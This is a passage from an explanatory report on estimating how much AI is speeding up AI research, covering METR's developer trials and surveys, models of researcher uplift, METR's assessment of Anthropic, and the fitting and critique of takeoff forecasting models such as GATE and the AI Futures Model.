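The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because it was measured with early-2025 tools and a few people who knew their projects very well. Kwa attributes part of the gap between what they believed and what was measured to their inexperience with AI. That gap remains more useful as evidence than the slowdown, because much of what modellers know about the present speedup still comes from self-reports.

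### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Ten developers from the first trial took part along with 47 new ones, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
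| Returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| New developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means working 1.22 times as fast. Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

But METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would prohibit it for half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

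A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. If AI cuts the time by 10% on four fifths of a developer's work and by 90% on the remaining fifth, the total saving is 26%. But if the developer submits only tasks from the four fifths, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, however many tasks it includes. Random assignment can't correct this error, because the developer chooses the tasks before they are assigned.

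Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after being assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

It is less clear how other problems bias the results. Developers who run several AI agents at once often do something else while they wait, so it is hard to measure how long each task took. Some developers also changed what they worked on to suit AI's strengths, or delivered work of a different quality. METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound on the speedup for these developers, but calls them only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had increased since early 2025.

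The bias will get worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that would gain most from AI are the first to leave the trial. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would prevent people from picking tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would also help, though those tasks would be less like people's real work.

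### Surveys and transcripts

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and the value of the work they produced.

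The median answer for speed was 3. For value, METR worded the question in three ways and got medians between 1.4 and 2. Value is closer to researcher uplift, and it can differ a lot from speed because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends one hour of a 40-hour week having AI build a data dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 59 hours without AI, a speedup of about 1.5. But if the dashboard is as useful as two hours of ordinary work, the week's output is only 2.5% more valuable.

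Comparing answers to different versions of the question helps check how carefully respondents thought about it. One version asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. Another asked how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work alone. The number of copies should be clearly higher because of the parallelization penalty, but METR did not find a clear difference, which suggests that respondents can't distinguish these quantities well.

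Other evidence also suggests that the answers are too high. METR's own staff, many of whom know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but they may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public output from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

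The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 in March 2025, 2 in March 2026 and an expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's trial was finding a slowdown at the time of the first figure. This is a reason to distrust the level of the answers more than their upward trend, though it doesn't prove an error, because the trial studied different people and measured time instead of value. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

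Anthropic's own surveys have produced higher numbers. The median among heavy users was 2, and it had risen to 4 by March 2026. *wunan's Shortform* quotes the earlier figure with some disbelief. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Records of what people do with AI avoid some of these problems. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with the coding agent Claude Code to put an upper bound on their gains. Transcripts have the opposite bias from the trials. They contain only the tasks that people chose to give to an agent, some of which nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and they leave out work where AI was no use. In principle, the two methods could bracket the true change in time per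 task, since a trial can lose the tasks best suited to AI while transcripts contain little else, but neither method measures researcher uplift.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, Kwa asked how large the researcher uplift could be, given the eightfold figure.

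Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If c is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and M is the increase in code output, then:

researcher uplift = M^c

With M = 8 and c = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83, even if AI does nothing for the rest of the work.

It might seem that the result should depend heavily on how well code can replace other kinds of research work. Kwa shows that it hardly does:

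| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup of each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much, they then need each hour of coding to become 23 times as productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out when output has risen about eightfold.

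The share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of the estimates people told him were reasonable. If the true share were one third, the uplift would be exactly 2, and at 30% it would be 1.9. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI.

Some code is also more valuable than other code, so Kwa tried a version in which AI helps much less with important code. In that version, a 27-fold speedup on minor code goes with a threefold speedup on important code, and the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83, the middle of that range, reduces it to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

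Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026, but AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. A harder objection is that researchers may now produce a lot of code that contributes little, perhaps because working with AI is fun. The model assumes that people divide their time in the way that is best for research. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt this, because its participants could not tell whether AI was saving them time.

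Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. If AI also sped up other research work by 30%, the basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

An uplift above 2 is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa cites a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall research speedup equals the uplift raised to the power of 0.55, because progress also depends on compute. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.77-fold, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5.

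### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and then tried to work out the cause, rather than estimating how much AI helps each researcher.

METR's staff worked on the project from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased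 models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup near 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including these models also made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

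The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so we have to assume whether a ten-point gain at the top of the scale is as much progress as one lower down. More benchmark results would not remove this problem.

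The estimate also depends on the choice of companies, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a low starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores the better guide.

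METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, but they think other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The researchers interviewed did not agree on the cause. One reported trying many more ideas because implementing each one no longer took a day or two, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

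The growth rate of such an index can double for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best public scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies developed reasoning models. AI contributed much less to research then. The 80% is therefore a separate judgment about causes, which the benchmark data can't confirm.

METR's two central estimates, taken at face value, imply a progress multiplier of about 1.8, since AI would account for 0.8 of the increase of 1 over the baseline. Researchers already had some help from AI during the baseline period, so the multiplier relative to no AI would be slightly higher.

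Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could describe where a redaction mattered, but readers have to rely on its judgment more than it would like. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

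Anthropic's confidential estimate was also just under 2, although in public it had said only that the factor was below 2. The agreement only weakly confirms METR's estimate because METR worked from Anthropic's records. METR's willingness to publish a higher figure than people had expected is better evidence of its independence. Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

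### How much uplift a doubling requires

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result in three steps:

1. Growing compute contributes part of the progress, and AI assistance has not sped up that part. Software progress must therefore be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for progress as a whole to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, to allow for doubt about METR's figure and about AI's share of it.
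2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, the researcher uplift is the square of the speedup in software, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra suggests, it may have reached about 10.

This is four times Kwa's central estimate for the same company a few months earlier. Some of the difference could be real, because the models improved in the meantime and Kwa left out everything except coding. But the calculation also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table repeats the first two steps with software responsible for half of past progress and AI for 80% of the acceleration:

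| Overall pace compared with the baseline | Part due to AI | Speedup in software progress | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

All four rows lie within the range that METR's team considered unsurprising. If the true figure is 1.4, the implied uplift is close to Kwa's. The uplift at Anthropic in October 2026 could therefore have been from about 2 to well above 10, even though the progress multiplier is known to within a factor of about two.

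Cotra points out that an uplift of 10 fits informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. The polls are weak support because staff voted with emoji and were asked about speed, and METR's survey found larger gains in speed than in value. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. If staff exaggerated their speed as much as respondents elsewhere may have, the uplift could be several times lower.

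The progress multiplier is the safest of the three quantities for a modeller to take from this evidence, provided it is used in the model as a multiplier on progress. Using 2 as the researcher uplift would make the simulated speedup far too small, and using 12 as the progress multiplier would make it far too large.

### From assistance to full automation

METR's assessment mostly concerns AI that helps people do research. Employees described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training, but people still chose the research direction. The evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work, and deciding which experiment to run next is complex work. A company could speed up everything except research taste and still see a large gain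 on benchmarks.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against models in which a compute shortage should already have stopped it, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close any bottleneck might be.

Even an exact measurement of today's speedup would be compatible with very different futures. A ρ of 0 and a ρ of -0.15 imply similar gains from a tenfold rise in labour, although only the second caps research input. To distinguish between these values, METR would need to know both the researcher uplift and the speedup in software to within a few percent, but its estimates of the overall pace alone range from 1.1 to 2.9.

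## Fitting a whole model to past AI progress

Besides estimating parameters one at a time, a modeller can fit a complete model, which means choosing values that make its output match AI's recent history. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose what the model must reproduce, such as the recent growth of software efficiency.
2. Fix some parameters with outside evidence, such as estimates from computer chess.
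3. Solve for the remaining parameters, so that the model's output comes as close as possible to the record.
4. Compare the fitted model with data that played no part in the fit, usually the most recent years.

Only the last step tests the model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters will match the data from the first step even if its equations are wrong.

### What GATE and the AI Futures Model reproduce

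*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its model of the whole economy, contains a simple example. Epoch AI applies the idea production function to software, with yearly research spending, I, as the input:

growth rate of A = k · I^λ · A^(-β)

The constant k converts spending into progress. Nobody can observe it, but the other quantities have rough values for the start of 2025. Epoch AI put software growth at 70% a year and spending at $5 billion. It derived a λ of 0.14 from computer chess and set A to 1 by definition. Solving for k gives 0.0307.

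Epoch AI also used the model to estimate what fraction of tasks computers had already automated. Computing's share of world output reached about 0.1% by the 2000s, and the model produces that share when computers do 10% of tasks.

Past data do not determine the two parameters that mainly set the pace of automation. One is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task. Epoch AI's default is 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The default comes from an earlier study that used the human brain and evolution as reference points. The other parameter sets how long before that point AI starts taking over tasks, and Epoch AI calls the evidence for it weak. Epoch AI considers the model's numerical predictions much less reliable than the general patterns it produces.

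The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model reproduces METR's time horizons, the growth of software efficiency in 2024 and an estimate of how much AI currently helps with coding. Its makers set the pace of coding automation as follows:

1. They run the model over past years with human researchers only, which gives an effective compute for each date. They can then plot time horizon against effective compute instead of against the calendar.
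2. They extend this trend to the time horizon that they think an Automated Coder needs, which gives the effective compute it requires.
3. They draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve reaches 100% at the effective compute from step 2, and they choose its slope so that present AI is worth having 1.8 times as many software engineers.

Two of the numbers in this procedure, the 1.8 and the time horizon in step 2, are judgments. One modeller's median for the horizon was about 125 years of work. Kwa considers even 3 years far more than AI needs before experiments and research taste become the main constraints. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes almost two years to grow from 3 years of work to 125.

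There are too few observations to determine all 33 parameters. They don't determine how quickly AI's research taste improves, so the modellers estimated that from how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills. They also don't determine how much a company with unlimited coders could achieve without more chips.

### Different parameters that fit the same past

Several sets of parameter values can often reproduce the same data almost equally well. O'Hagan (2015) calls this problem equifinality in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of slides on statistical fitting.

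Even the simple equation from GATE has this problem. Because A equals 1 at the start, A^(-β) also equals 1 whatever β is, so every β in Epoch AI's range of 0.1 to 1 matches present growth exactly. But once software is 100 times as efficient (A = 100), the same research spending would produce growth of 44% a year with a β of 0.1 and only 0.7% with a β of 1.

The time horizon trend has a similar problem. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, 15 doublings take 60 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 15 doublings take 32 months. After two doublings, the curves are less than two weeks apart, which is too little for anyone to tell which is right. In December 2025, switching from an accelerating curve to a steady one moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

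Models with different equations can also fit the same past progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that software progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour. Its model reproduces the steady growth of both compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025. The model also implies that time horizon should rise as a fixed power of training compute when the algorithms stay the same. The paper tests this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families.

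Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models could pass the same test. The AI Futures Model also fits the time horizon trend, but it allows AI labour to speed up progress. The two models' forecasts diverge if compute growth slows. In the compute-only model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, it forecasts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The compute-only model assumes that a self-sustaining acceleration cannot happen with constant compute, so its good fit is not evidence against one.

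### Three explanations for faster progress at Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before gave modellers something new to fit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks which parameters it should change. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, as far as compute allows.
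3. More research effort produces better AI.

Davidson raised his estimate of the first stage most, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have produced a lot of additional labour. He raised the second less. Progress sped up without faster growth in compute, which he thinks rules out the strongest compute bottlenecks but not ones that appear later. He raised the third only a little, because he thinks part of the speedup came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which made progress easier.

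These judgments depend on one another. Someone who doubts that AI has supplied much labour still has to explain why progress sped up, and should therefore believe more strongly that research effort pays off. The table shows three combinations that all double the pace. It multiplies the increase in labour, raised to a power that reflects limited compute, by the change in how much a given effort achieves:

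| Explanation | Increase in labour | Power | Gain per unit of effort | Pace now | Pace with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies a lot of labour | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Compute matters little | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Progress has become easier | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 14 |

All three rows fit METR's estimate equally well, but they differ tenfold in the pace they imply for a company with 100 times the labour, even before accounting for diminishing returns.

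Davidson's argument against strong bottlenecks also depends on the first stage. With a σ of 0.45 and equal weights, compute would limit the speedup from AI labour to a factor of 1.8. If AI labour made software progress 2.6 times as fast, that σ is ruled out. But if AI labour sped it up by a factor of only 1.5, and the rest came from progress becoming easier, a σ of 0.45 is still possible.

He concludes that full automation will arrive sooner than he had thought, but that progress could still speed up or slow down afterwards. The distinction is reasonable because the acceleration at Anthropic happened while people still directed the research.

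### When the equations are wrong

Equifinality makes it hard to find the right parameter values. If the equations are wrong, fitting can also produce a precise estimate of a false value. Statisticians call the gap between a model with its best parameter values and reality model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (calibration here means fitting), proposed including it explicitly:

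observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses a simple machine to show what happens without the middle term. The machine turns effort, x, into work. In the model, the work is θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction wastes a larger share of the effort as x rises, so the real machine produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

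O'Hagan lists the values of θ that result from fitting the straight line to noisy observations, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
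| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the estimate is three standard deviations below the true value with 11 observations and more than six below with 91, so more data make the modeller more confident in a wrong estimate.

The estimate also falls when the data come from higher levels of effort, although the machine's true efficiency is constant. A modeller of AI progress could look for the same warning sign by fitting a model to different periods and comparing the parameter values. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern.

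The fitted line becomes less accurate outside the range of the data. With unlimited observations up to an effort of 4, it overestimates the work by 13% at an effort of 6 and by 74% at 20. Using the true efficiency would make the errors even larger, at 30% and 100%, because the equation itself is wrong. Simulations of full automation extrapolate much further than this.

In models of AI progress, a parameter can similarly absorb the effect of a missing input. For example, r does this if a modeller leaves compute growth out of Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI.

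A discrepancy term solves only part of the problem. If it can take any shape, it can account for the gap between the model and the data at any value of θ, so the data no longer determine θ. In the machine example, the estimate became much less precise, did not improve with more data and still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions were good within the range of the data but not far beyond it.

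Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only by adding realistic information about the discrepancy, such as that it is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort increases. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) notes that such information is not easy to obtain. An engineer knows that friction reduces work, but nobody knows even the direction of the error in the idea production function after full automation. A limit on parallel work would make the function's predicted progress too fast, while AI researchers who coordinate better than people would make it too slow.

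The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much a model's equations can affect its forecast. With one modeller's median parameters, its April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its December model predicted one in December 2031. The modellers attribute about three of the five years to changes in how they modelled research, one to new parameter values and one to slower projected growth in compute and staff. The earlier model had neglected diminishing returns to software research, left out experiment compute and assumed larger speedups from AI that could not yet automate all coding.

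### The dispute over AI 2027

The April model accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. In a long review of the model, the critic titotal objected that it had very little empirical validation. Titotal saw no support in the data for a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, and considered the model's specific accelerating curve arbitrary.

Another objection concerned RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks. To estimate when AI would reach top scores, the modellers fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, set its upper limit themselves and then adjusted the date by judgment. titotal criticised them for not simply using the fitted curve.

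Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They offered titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and admitted that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run. Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he argued that a model restricted to well-measured factors would leave out important ones. He also argued that a RE-Bench curve that levelled off at 0.5 made no sense, because existing solutions scored 1.0.

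Lifland is right about RE-Bench, because scores from the lower part of an S-shaped curve reveal little about its top. titotal has the stronger case on the time horizon. Lifland had given the accelerating curve a probability of 45% based on theoretical arguments, such as that going from 100 years to 1,000 should be much easier than going from 1 day to 10. That may be true, but the past data couldn't confirm it, and the choice of curve strongly affected the forecast. Choosing a steady exponential is also a judgment, so modellers should publish results for several curves that fit about equally well.

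### What the past can test

Data that arrive after a model is published can test it, because its makers could not have fitted the model to them. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. Updating these inputs moves the model's median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

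Faster growth matters a lot, as a rough calculation with GATE's defaults shows. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations, so effective compute has to grow about 60 billion-fold to reach 10^36.5. Without any speedup from automation, this takes 15 years if effective compute grows 5-fold a year, but 10 years if it grows 13-fold.

The April 2025 model from the AI Futures Project erred in the opposite direction on one measure. The time horizon at 80% reliability grew more slowly than the model's median parameters implied, and correcting this moved the forecast 0.6 years later. Both checks revealed errors in growth rates, but neither tested the feedback loop or the compute required for full automation. Davidson, like Epoch AI, had estimated that compute by comparison with the human brain.

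The feedback loop is harder to test because, as Kwa pointed out, AI automated very little research before 2025. In his model for METR, if AI could do 20% of research tasks, researcher uplift would be 1.25. With his exponents for labour of 0.1 to 0.3, this speeds up research by only 2% to 7%. Estimates of past software progress are far too imprecise to detect such a difference, so a model with no feedback loop would fit the years before 2025 about equally well.

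More recent data could be more useful. Kwa has suggested fitting the automation curve to the rise in uplift since 2025. He assumed that AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% (an uplift of 1.6) a year later. If effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, the curve reaches 95% around the start of 2030.

This result is very sensitive to the two starting values. The 1.6 came from an outdated figure on the AI Futures Project's website, and the modellers' actual estimate was 1.8. With 1.8, the result falls from four years to 2.7 years. If AI could do only 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, it falls to 1.6 years. One of the modellers replied that there was too little evidence about uplift, or about the shape of its trend, to narrow the forecasts much.

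Kwa proposes repeating uplift studies over time and counting how many kinds of work AI takes over each year. Researchers could also give older AI models the tasks that people now assign to newer ones. This would give modellers evidence about earlier stages of automation that nobody measured at the time, so they would not have to wait years for a longer record.

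## What AI researchers say about hypothetical laboratories

No company has fully automated its research, so some modellers describe an imaginary laboratory to AI researchers and ask how fast it would make progress. The answers supply values that past data can't, such as how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow research down. Most of these surveys had 12 respondents or fewer.

### Thirty copies of every employee

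Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company that replaces every employee with 30 AI copies, each 30 times as fast. Forethought later simulated this company. In the interviews, however, the company's compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the recent rate, and it has extra chips to run the copies.

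The researchers picked a project of their own that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster this company would have finished it. They then estimated how quickly it would make the AI progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years, though some answered for other periods:

| Researcher | Speedup of own project | Time needed for normal progress | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
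| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4 to 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5, then 2 to 2.5, then 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 years | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly over 30 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 to 4 | 10, then 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 to 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the overall speedup as between 2 and 20 and emphasises how unsure the researchers were. The geometric mean is about 5, but drops to 3.6 without Researcher 3.

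The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to happen 10 times as fast and the next seven years' worth only about twice as fast. Researcher 1 expected the pace to keep rising. A modeller who uses only the average would miss this disagreement about whether progress accelerates or fades after automation.

Most of the researchers named compute as the main limit, particularly the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so extra labour would not help enormously. The interviewers asked how AI labour might get around this, for example by removing bugs, designing better experiments, running smaller ones or allocating resources better. Estimates of how much better allocation alone would speed up a project ranged from 5% to 100-fold.

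Researchers disagreed just as much about experiment design. One thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as possible. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might find more of them. One pointed out that some techniques work only in large models, so researchers who tested them in small models would wrongly reject them.

The detailed answers often don't match the overall ones. Researcher 3 gave an overall speedup of 20, but their lowest figures for the four improvements multiply to 400. Researcher 5's lowest figures multiply to about 1.5, although they gave an overall speedup of at least 3. Most of these figures apply only to the experimental part of a project, so they need not match the overall speedup exactly, but the gaps suggest that the researchers had no settled estimate.

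### The polls behind AI 2027

To estimate how much automated researchers would speed up progress in the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, combined these interviews with several informal polls:

| Respondents | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | Speed of research with 10 times the compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | Speed of research with 10 times the compute | 1.18 |
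| The same Slack group | Speed of research with a tenth of the compute | 0.6 |
| 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Speed of a company with only its best researchers, compared with only median ones | 6.25 |
| The same 8 people | The same comparison for research taste alone | 3.25 |

In the Twitter poll, 26% of people chose less than 20% faster, 38% chose 20% to 200% faster and 37% chose more than twice as fast. The last two options overlap as Kokotajlo and Lifland report them, because 200% faster means three times as fast. The median is about two thirds of the way through the middle option, which is about 1.7 times as fast if that option ended at twice as fast, or about 2.4 times if it ended at three times as fast.

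The Slack figure for a tenth of the compute comes from only five people. One of them answered 1 for theoretical research and 0.5 for experimental research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted this as two answers. Without the answer about theory, the median would be 0.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then used their judgment to lower the figure from 0.6 to 0.4, because researchers at leading AI companies depend more on compute.

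That adjustment was in the right direction. In the constant-elasticity formula, a gain of 18% from ten times the compute and a loss of 40% from a tenth of the compute imply a σ of about 0.6 and a weight on compute of only about 12%. At OpenAI, compute is well over half of research spending, so the Slack group's answers describe research that needs far fewer chips than OpenAI's.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the modellers asked friends the question about the best researchers. It is easier to answer than a question about 900 times as much labour, because the respondents have worked with both excellent and average colleagues. But Kokotajlo and Lifland only paraphrase the question, so it is unclear whether "the best" means one exceptional person or the top few. The answer also depends on the size of the group, since the best of 1,000 people will usually be further above the median than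 the best of 10.

In late 2024, the modellers also asked four researchers at leading companies how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress at their company. They answered around 1.1 to 1.2. A longer list of replies up to March 2025 contains 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents had confused a speedup of labour with a speedup of progress. The AI 2027 website used 1.05 for December 2024, partly because of this confusion and partly because it measured the speedup from a later starting year.

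### Research taste and Epoch AI's internal poll

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of a median one. It also assumes that each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by the same factor, which works out at about 1.5. The modellers compared the second assumption with 12 people's answers.

In those answers, the gain per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two was 1.01 if respondents were thinking of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. This supports the assumption within the human range, though the modellers advise great caution about such a small survey. The model also applies the assumption to AI systems with better taste than any human. For example, a system nine standard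 deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median taste, and no respondent has seen taste close to that level.

In 2023, Epoch AI polled its own staff to set parameters for its Direct Approach model, which estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI to write scientific text that experts could not tell from their own. The poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for how much text a judge would need to read to tell the difference. Staff also estimated how many times as much text a human judge needs as a perfect statistical one. The median was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Epoch AI calls this perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. It does not report how many people took part in the poll.

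One of the polled values can be compared with data. The poll put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at between 2.2-fold and 5.6-fold a year. In July 2023, Epoch AI replaced this with an estimate from computer vision of 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold, which it later revised to between 1.8-fold and 6-fold. The poll was fairly accurate, although its lower end was too high. But algorithmic efficiency has a historical record, and members of Epoch AI's staff had already published research on it, so the poll's success is weak evidence that polls work for parameters with no such record.

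### Where researchers agree and disagree

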